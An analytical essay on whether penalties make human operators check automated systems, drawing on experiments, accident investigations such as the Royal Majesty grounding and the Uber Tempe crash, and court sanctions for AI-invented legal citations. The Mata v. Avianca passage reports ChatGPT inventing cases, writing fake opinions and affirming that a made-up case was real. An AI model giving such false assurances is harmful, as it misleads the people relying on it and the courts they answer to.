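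If indifference causes the bias, a penalty should help by giving people something to lose. But the review's count of studies doesn't isolate the effect of having something at stake. It covers only a few studies and is inexact, because the review lists one of the nine twice and sorts them into three groups that add up to ten. The experts also knew more than the crowd workers, so they could have spotted wrong advice more easily without caring more. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present.

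Evidence from outside the survey suggests that high stakes fall far short of eliminating automation bias. The clinicians who accepted a computer's wrong readings of heart tracings had real patients, and the pilots in the simulator knew how dangerous it would be to shut down the wrong engine in flight. Experiments with crowd workers seem to exaggerate automation bias among professionals, but that does not mean professionals are free of it.

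People can also have a stake in an outcome without feeling responsible for it, and a system's design can weaken their sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Six possible actions appeared each time, and an AI blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

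People who had only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. People with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, so this hardly counted as a choice. People with a single option also decided faster and more accurately in the earlier emergencies, because the AI had left them only the right action. Those with two or four options were not significantly more accurate than those with six.

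The study measured feelings about blame and did not test whether those feelings affected vigilance. Its participants had no experience of this work and faced no real consequences. Still, it suggests a problem with penalizing people whose job is to approve a machine's proposals. If their only alternative to approval is to do nothing, they may reasonably feel that the decision was never theirs. Punishing them then looks more like scapegoating than correcting carelessness. A second workable option would preserve their feeling of responsibility, but wouldn't guarantee that they used the option well.

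### The missing experiment on harsher penalties

None of these experiments punished anyone for missing an automation failure, so none tested whether vigilance rises with the size of the penalty. The accountability studies compared participants who expected an interview with participants who didn't. In the personnel experiment, the interview never took place. The search experiments varied rewards, and their tasks involved no automated tool. Rauhut and Junker compared a small penalty with a large one, but the penalties were for deliberate theft. All the drivers in the Tesla trial faced the same sequence of reminders and lockouts, so the trial can't show how they would have behaved under a milder or harsher one.

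We also learn little from the interviews about how long any effect lasts. Wilkins says that most accountability experiments are short and that nobody knows whether the pressure wears off. The ten-month forecasting study is an exception, but its participants kept receiving scores. According to Wilkins, an earlier review found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know the views of the person they would answer to. A penalty that everyone knows about meets the first condition but is less likely to meet the second, because professionals usually have a fair idea of what a manager or a court wants to hear and can prepare a record that satisfies it.

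Researchers could test this directly by giving people a tool that errs 1% of the time, making each check take effort worth 10 cents, and randomly assigning how much they lose from their pay for each error they let through. If a check always catches an error when there is one, and every uncaught error is punished, the smallest effective penalty under the threshold model is $10. Deductions of $1 and $5 should have almost no effect, while $20 should make nearly everyone check. People who believe the tool errs only 0.1% of the time should respond only to deductions above $100. If people kept missing errors even at $200, a failure to think about checking at all would be a more likely explanation than a false belief about the tool.

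## Accident investigations and the punishment of individual operators

People have lost their jobs and licences and faced prison after missing an automated system's failure. Accident reports and court records describe their conduct in more detail than most experiments do. Many of the best reports come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame.

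### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a GPS antenna cable that disconnected less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The cable ran across an area where people sometimes walked, so someone may have tripped over it, but the investigators could not establish the cause. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL"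 and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the false positions while the wind pushed the ship west at about half a mile an hour.

The crew had two checks on the ship's position, but neither was independent. Officers plotted the position on a paper chart every hour using the GPS receiver's reading. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but once the receiver was dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they always agreed. The ship also had Loran-C, an independent system that used radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB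 concluded that nobody had deliberately made the comparison, because the discrepancy would have been hard to miss.

On the last evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A buoy appeared on the radar at about the right time and place, but it was probably a different one, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the ship's master that it had gone by, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported high red lights and later blue and white water ahead, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. A depth alarm might have given 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

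The NTSB named four causes: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The cruise line dismissed the second officer. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticizes the investigators for concentrating on automation and neglecting basic seamanship. A focus on seamanship would place more of the responsibility on the officers.

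A heavier penalty probably could not have made anyone notice the letters "DR". Three officers in turn copied coordinates from the screen that displayed the letters without registering them, like the people in Duley's experiment who looked straight at the gauges and missed the failures. The false report about the buoy was a choice, and the master's standing orders already forbade it. But the second officer apparently believed that the ship was on course, so the threat of punishment for running aground would have seemed irrelevant. A harsher penalty for missing a buoy might even have made the officer more tempted to lie.

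### Four cases of punishment

The four cases below ended in penalties for the people who were using the automation. None of them went to prison for it.

| Event | Main penalty | Time from event to penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Three years' supervised probation | 5 years 4 months |
| Tesla on Autopilot, Gardena, 2019 | Two years' probation | About 3½ years |
| Northwest Airlines Flight 188, 2009 | Loss of pilots' licences | 6 days |
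| Drug error at Vanderbilt hospital, 2017 | Loss of nursing licence, then three years' probation | About 3½ years to loss of licence |

In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path, because it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" and discarded her earlier positions each time. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the response to the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with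 each other.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. A car travelling at 45 mph covers a third of a mile in that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) gives the defence's account, in which that phone lay on the passenger seat and Vasquez was reading work messages on another one. No jury had to decide whether this was true, because prosecutors dropped the negligent homicide charge in return for a guilty plea to endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also requires Vasquez to pay restitution but does not set the amount.

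On either account, looking at a phone was a choice, so a threat could have influenced it. But operators already faced a serious threat, since Uber's rules allowed dismissal for using a phone while operating a car and Arizona law forbade drivers to watch video. Punishment was uncertain, however. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine of them. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and supervisors seldom watched recordings from the in-car cameras unless someone had reported a colleague. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

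After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and rewrote its own software. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. The cameras make it far more certain that a distracted operator will be caught, but the new software might have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking at the phone.

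Kevin Aziz Riad's case in Gardena, California, was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver who was using partial automation. His Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence and faced more than seven years in prison. His sentence included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

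A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes but that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. This is consistent with a driver whose attention had drifted while the car drove itself. It is also consistent with a driver who had learned to satisfy the sensor and was looking at something else, as people did in the month-long Tesla trial. Only the second driver would have made a choice that the threat of prison could influence.

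The Associated Press article *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning to other drivers. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to update their software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says the update added more prominent alerts and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also let owners ignore some of the new safety features, and regulators opened another investigation four months later.

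The pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 received the quickest penalty. In October 2009 they flew an Airbus A320 more than 100 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, while the autopilot held their course and altitude. They had taken out their laptops to discuss a new scheduling system, and for over an hour they did not speak to air traffic controllers. They realised where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask about the arrival time. The NTSB attributed the incident to the pilots becoming distracted by conversation and activities unrelated to the flight.

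The pilots knowingly broke company policy when they opened their laptops, but they did not mean to lose track of an hour. A threat could therefore have worked only when they were deciding whether to open the laptops and could still see them as a risk. They already stood to lose their careers, and possibly their lives, but nobody outside the cockpit could see what they were doing. The penalty probably made other pilots more wary of laptops for a time. American regulators banned the personal use of such devices on airline flight decks in 2014, but neither measure gave pilots anything to do during the quiet hours of a long flight.

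In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to a computerised drug cabinet for a sedative, Versed. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so typing "VE" did not bring up Versed. Vaught used an override that gave access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and the patient, Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught reported the error as soon as it came to light. The hospital dismissed her, the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect in 2022.

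This is only partly a case of automation complacency, because the cabinet gave no wrong advice. Vaught told the nursing board about becoming "complacent" and being distracted by a trainee. Using the override was a choice, but Vaught testified that nurses at the hospital did it every day, and a threat to punish a daily practice is believable only if managers stop relying on it. Taking the wrong vial was a slip. The hospital submitted a plan to correct its procedures after federal inspectors threatened its Medicare funding. Makers of drug cabinets have since introduced searches that require five letters of a drug's name, which would have stopped "VE" from bringing up vecuronium.

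### Dividing fault between driver and manufacturer

Investigators of recent crashes involving partial automation have blamed both drivers and carmakers. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary cars on highways. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's infotainment display just before a 74 mph impact that killed one person, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

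In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the driver was drunk, probably using a phone and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation had contributed to the driver's distraction, and that Ford shared responsibility because its BlueCruise system allowed the excessive speed. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. According to Newsday, the case still had no trial date in March 2026. American drivers generally know that drunk driving is punished, so a heavier penalty for misusing BlueCruise probably would not have added much deterrence. The NTSB's recommendations, which include better driver monitoring and limits on speeding, would affect every driver who turns the system on.

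Juries can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer by percentage. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had bent down to look for a dropped phone while his foot was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Other juries have sided with the manufacturer, including one in California that in 2023 rejected a claim that a defect in Autopilot had caused a fatal crash.

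McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him of an obstacle and brake. Under the threshold model, a penalty has little effect on someone who believes this. A manufacturer is better able to respond to a penalty because it can use data from its whole fleet to estimate how often its system fails and how often drivers look away, and its managers have months to weigh the cost of a design change. Tesla also had early evidence of the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which Jon McNeill, then the company's president, described testing Autopilot in 2016 and driving past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

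However, $243 million is only about 0.25% of Tesla's revenue for 2024. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for one of the families in the Gardena case, told the Associated Press that one large judgment would probably not change the company's behaviour, although a series of them might. The problem is again the certainty of the penalty, since a manufacturer that wins most of its cases can treat an occasional loss as a cost of business.

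### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when an automated system fails, a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator had limited control over the system but was the last human who could have intervened, so the failure looks like the operator's error.

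In the Tempe case, Uber decided to test with one operator instead of two, switch off the Volvo's emergency braking and delay emergency braking by its own system. Vasquez, the operator, had no say in these decisions. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019 and charged Vasquez the following year. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly.

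But an attentive operator had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, and Vasquez alone decided where to look. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The person with the least control over a system's design can still have the most control over the last few seconds before a crash, and the idea of a moral crumple zone can obscure this. The idea applies better to the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had an alarm that could not detect the failure and no formal training in the system.

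Some reasons to hold operators responsible do not depend on deterrence. Lorena Ochoa, whose husband died in Gardena, wanted the driver, Aziz Riad, to go to prison for taking a life, and also wanted harsher consequences for Tesla. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the Associated Press that two arguments in the case are correct: people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, and there was no evidence that Aziz Riad meant to kill anyone. A society may decide that gross negligence deserves punishment even if punishing it prevents nothing. If so, it should defend the sentence on that ground and not count it as a safety measure.

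Operators are not always the ones blamed, either. Kahn and colleagues observe that American authorities and news outlets tend to attribute road crashes to individual drivers, but that people often blame the software when a car is driving itself. They also describe a scandal in which the punisher, Britain's Post Office, was the one that relied too much on a machine. It trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches.

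### The dispute over "complacency"

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in 2004 that complacency is a "folk model", a familiar word that people mistake for an explanation. On their view, an investigator who concludes that a crew was complacent because it missed a warning has only given the error another name, since the missed warning is the sole sign of complacency. No evidence could refute such a claim, and it discourages further questions, such as why the warning lasted only one second.

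Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 to this and related criticisms. They argued that concepts such as trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) are scientific, and that researchers can measure them separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions. Complacency can meet the same standard, because researchers can record how often people look at an automated display, as Metzger and Parasuraman did with air traffic controllers, and can predict when people will look less.

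The reply works for experiments, but not for every accident report. In Tempe, a camera recorded where Vasquez was looking throughout the trip, so there is evidence of poor monitoring apart from the crash. Nobody recorded where the officers of the Royal Majesty were looking, and the NTSB inferred their over-reliance largely from their testimony and from what they missed. It was suitably cautious about the reason, writing that they "may have believed" that a system with a good record of over three years needed no second source. Even in Tempe, it is debatable how much the word "complacency" adds. The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but people also watch television at work because they are bored or because nobody checks. A court that treats complacency as a character flaw will favour punishment, while one that treats it as a predictable result of monitoring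 a reliable machine will ask why the employer did not plan for it.

### What accident records leave out

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. A reader of the Royal Majesty report knows that the red lights were on Nantucket, whereas the second officer saw a map that showed the ship in the correct lane. Hindsight bias is less of a problem when investigators rely on a rule that existed before the accident, such as the rule of good watchkeeping that officers identify buoys by sight.

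Accident records also omit the occasions when nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If all the operators had looked down as much as Vasquez did on the fatal trip, about 16,000 of those passes would have had nobody watching the road at any given point on the route. Nobody knows the true number, so nobody can calculate how much a glance at a phone raised the risk, or how many operators broke the rule for each one who was caught.

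Vasquez, the Northwest pilots and the drunk driver in Philadelphia all ignored serious threats, but their cases do not show that threats are useless, because accident reports are where one would expect to find the people whom threats failed to deter. Operators who left their phones in their bags for fear of dismissal, and then braked for a pedestrian, do not appear in any report. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to observe ordinary trips before and after a change in the penalty.

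Prosecutors also influence which cases reach court. It is much easier to prove that an operator was streaming a video or had been drinking than to prove a lapse of attention, and a jury is more likely to condemn that conduct. Prosecutions therefore probably overrepresent chosen distraction. A reader who knew automation failures only from court cases would conclude that most involve a deliberate breach, and would overestimate what penalties can achieve.

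### Patriot and AEGIS

Two American air-defence systems show how much an operator's reliance on automation depends on the organisation. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS, which protects ships. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their decision to fire was a commission error by the usual definition, but a Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army operated Patriot largely automatically and trained its crews to trust the software.

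AEGIS crews have made the opposite mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were exchanging fire with Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending to attack. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can reduce automation bias but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress.

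The comparison is only an illustration, because the two services differ in much more than their attitude to automation, and a few disasters are weak evidence of how often each system's crews made errors. It does show why threatening individual operators is a crude way to prevent these errors. A Patriot operator who fears punishment for shooting down a friendly aircraft will hold fire more often, including when the target is a real missile. Deciding how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other is the Army's job, and the Army also controls crews' training, their procedures and how long they have to decide.

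## Court sanctions for citations invented by AI

Since 2023, judges have fined, suspended and publicly reprimanded lawyers for citing court cases that an AI had made up, and the largest monetary sanction has grown more than twentyfold. These cases are the closest thing to a public test of whether rising penalties make people check a tool's output, because looking up a case takes a few minutes, a named lawyer signs each document, and the legal press reports the penalties to the lawyers judges hope to deter.

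### How an invented case reaches a judge

A lawyer's brief has to show that earlier decisions support its argument. A language model asked for such decisions writes citations in the proper form, with party names, a court, a volume and a page number, whether or not the cases exist. Invented citations are known as hallucinations. If the lawyer files the draft without looking up the cases, the opposing side and the judge have to check them, and both can miss the problem. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial judge issued an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared and that relied on cases that did not exist.

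Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the roughly 8,000 cases they cited. The early versions got around 25% of their citations wrong, either inventing the case or attaching the wrong name to a real one. The error rate fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors fall at random, an unchecked brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the mid-2024 rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. A lawyer who checked nothing in 2024 would therefore often have filed a brief with no false citations and learned that checking was unnecessary. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a test in which commercial legal research tools also hallucinated, on 17% to 33% of queries.

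In American federal courts, the main rule against filings with invented citations is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A judge who finds a violation can choose whether to impose a sanction, which must be no heavier than needed to deter that lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the violation.

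The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented when they opposed a motion to dismiss the claim. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) reports that one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

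The story became famous, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, after at least 20 new cases in one month, he called this hope naive (Willison, 2025).

### From $5,000 to $110,000

Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, compiled its tracker from court orders. The table shows some of the sanctions in the tracker, along with the award of legal fees in ByoPlanet, which Rodriguez also reports.

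| Case | Date of sanction | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, New York | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| Gauthier v. Goodyear, Texas | November 2024 | $2,000 and a course on AI |
| Lacey v. State Farm, California | May 2025 | $31,100 from two law firms |
| ByoPlanet v. Johansson, Florida | Summer 2025 | $85,567.75 in fees and costs |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 and dismissal of the claims |
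| Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission | March 2026 | $10,000 |
| Lnu v. Blanche, western federal appeals court | June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court for two lawyers |

In ByoPlanet, a lawyer misused AI in four related lawsuits. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay for all the time the other side spent responding to filings that contained invented cases and quotations.

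In Couvrette, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiff sought $12 million from her two brothers, according to the ABA Journal. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that her side's three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The judge charged her main lawyer $500 for each case and $1,000 for each quotation, or $15,500 in all, and later added $94,704.38 for the other side's fees and costs. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that a local lawyer who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case had to pay 15% of the fees. The client lost the chance to pursue her claims, so the most severe part of the sanction may have fallen on someone who was unable to check the citations.

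In Doiban, an Oregon state court considered a similar scale of penalties, under which the lawyer would have owed $16,500 or more for at least 15 fake cases and nine fake quotations. The court reduced the penalty to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had offered an explanation and adopted new procedures.

Fees made up 86% of the total in Couvrette, and they may matter more than the fines to a lawyer who weighs the cost of checking. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, a $500 fine for each fake case would amount to only about $6 per unchecked citation, even if every fake case came to light. A few minutes of most lawyers' time is worth more than that, so the fine alone would not make checking worthwhile. With fees included, the lawyers in Couvrette paid about $4,800 for each fake case or quotation, which raises the expected cost to $59 per unchecked citation.

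But typical penalties have not risen nearly as much as the largest ones. Rodriguez found that Rule 11 fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500 in cases up to late 2025. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had violated Rule 11 by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. A lawyer who followed the news closely would know that a ruinous penalty was possible but would have little reason to think it likely.

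### The argument that sanctions have failed

Charlotin's database covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison, and 712 in late December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. Demir gives a later total of 2,203, of which 1,264 date from 2026. In Britain, a tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

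Vaquill AI counted the American decisions in the database that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by about 10 October.

Rodriguez concludes from the growing number of cases that Rule 11 sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and proposes changes based on the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Under one proposal, rulemakers would state that a reasonable inquiry means confirming that every authority exists and supports the point for which the lawyer cites it, and that carelessness is enough for a violation. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith when a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side. For that reason, a judge there in 2024 did not sanction a lawyer who had cited three invented cases, because the lawyer had shown at most "extreme carelessness".

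Rodriguez would also abolish the "safe harbor" for invented citations. At present, a party who asks for sanctions must first warn the other side, which then has 21 days to withdraw the document without penalty. The last main proposal is to extend fee-shifting to proceedings that judges start themselves, which are most of these proceedings. Rule 11 currently allows judges to award legal fees only when a party has asked for sanctions.

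Most of these changes would make punishment more likely or faster, which is more promising than just raising fines. Fee-shifting would also pay opponents for finding fake citations, and in the inspection game the inspector's reward is what reduces neglect. Abolishing the safe harbor could discourage lawyers from promptly withdrawing false citations, because doing so would no longer spare them a penalty.

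Several judges share Rodriguez's view. In Johnson v. Dunn, an Alabama case from July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco disqualified three lawyers from the case and reprimanded them publicly instead of fining them. Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* quotes her reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

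### What else could have raised the count

The judges' conclusion does not follow from the number of cases alone. Sanctions could have made most lawyers more careful while the number of cases rose anyway, because far more lawyers were using AI. The conclusion depends on the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations, which is unknown because nobody has counted AI-assisted filings.

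By Vaquill AI's count, decisions involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. If courts were equally likely to detect and write about a fake citation in both years, AI-assisted filings would have had to grow about fifteenfold for the rate of fake citations per filing to stay the same.

The available surveys make that much growth look unlikely, though they don't rule it out. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one work purpose. If the number of users had grown fifteenfold in a year, fewer than 4% of these lawyers would have been using it in 2024. If the number had only doubled, each user would have had to file about seven times as many AI-assisted documents. That is possible, because someone who used AI for emails in 2024 may have started using it for briefs in 2025. The survey has no figure for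 how many lawyers used it for court filings.

Detection probably also improved. After Mata, judges and opposing lawyers knew what to look for, and some courts began to expect lawyers to report fake citations they found in the other side's filings. If AI-assisted filings grew fivefold and the chance of detection tripled, the number of detected cases would rise fifteenfold even if lawyers checked just as carefully as before.

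The database also gets more complete with time. Demir's figures imply that 939 cases date from before 2026, but the database had only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 200 older decisions since then. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better record-keeping, and the count for 2026 will probably keep rising after the year ends.

Another problem is the delay between an error and its sanction. In Doiban, the other side had pointed out the fake citations by April 2025, but the court didn't impose the sanction until March 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions in Delaware for a brief filed the year before. Many decisions from early 2026 therefore concern briefs that lawyers wrote before the award in Couvrette, and can't show whether it deterred anyone.

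The worldwide totals are an especially poor test of whether professional penalties deter errors, because most of the people in the American cases are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American decisions in the database in October 2026, about 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose and little reason to follow news about sanctions.

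People without lawyers are therefore a useful comparison group. They use many of the same chatbots as lawyers and appear before many of the same judges, so wider use of AI and better detection should affect both groups. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* counted 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people without one in the database as it stood in October 2025. A year later, the lawyers' cases had grown 5.1-fold and the others 5.5-fold. If penalties aimed at lawyers had made them much more careful, their cases should have grown much more slowly than the others.

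This is a little better than the raw count as evidence that sanctions haven't achieved much, but it is still weak. Lawyers may have adopted AI faster than the public did, which would hide a deterrent effect. People without lawyers also face penalties, such as having their claims dismissed. And a year is a short time given how far decisions lag behind filings.

The growth in lawyers' cases has slowed. At the pace of roughly its first nine months, 2026 would end with about 465 decisions, a little over twice as many as 2025. Sanctions might have contributed, but if more than half of lawyers were already using AI in 2025, the number of users could not have grown fifteenfold again, with or without sanctions.

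A proper test is possible because court filings are public, including those with no errors. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each month, look up every citation, and see whether the share of fakes fell after a heavy sanction in one district compared with nearby districts. This would avoid the delay and would not depend on judges noticing the problem, though it would not show which briefs lawyers had written with AI.

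### Lawyers who had been warned

Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases. Four of them appeared in two cases each, and the fifth appeared in four cases. Most of the lawyers in the database had therefore not been caught again, which is weak evidence that punishment deters the person punished. But some had been caught only recently, and others may have kept filing unchecked citations without being caught again. The repeat cases do not clearly show that sanctions failed either. The four rulings criticising one lawyer all came within 30 days, so that lawyer had probably filed some of the later documents before the first ruling.

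Other lawyers continued after a direct warning. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, Flycatcher, in which a lawyer filed a brief with false citations in June 2025. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, the lawyer submitted a third document with another invented case. The judge entered judgment against the client and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* reports that in LiveVideo, another New York case, the invented citations continued even in the papers opposing sanctions.

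These lawyers very likely knew about the threat. Court records, like accident reports, over-represent people whom threats fail to deter, but these cases still show that someone can know a penalty is imminent and skip a check that takes minutes.

In Johnson v. Dunn, a partner at Butler Snow, a large firm, inserted the invented citations. The judge noted the firm's repeated warnings about AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). News From The States reports that the partner admitted knowing that using AI to find citations broke the firm's policy, and not verifying them. By Reason's definition, this was a violation, the kind of failure a penalty should be best able to prevent. The firm's threat of punishment may have been weak because nobody routinely checked whether lawyers followed the policy.

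A colleague who led the practice group had skimmed one of the motions without checking its legal authorities, because the partner had already reviewed it. In more than a decade of working together, the colleague had never known the partner to add a citation without validating it. The colleague's trust in the partner was much like complacency about a reliable tool. An outside firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the team's filings and found no other invented cases.

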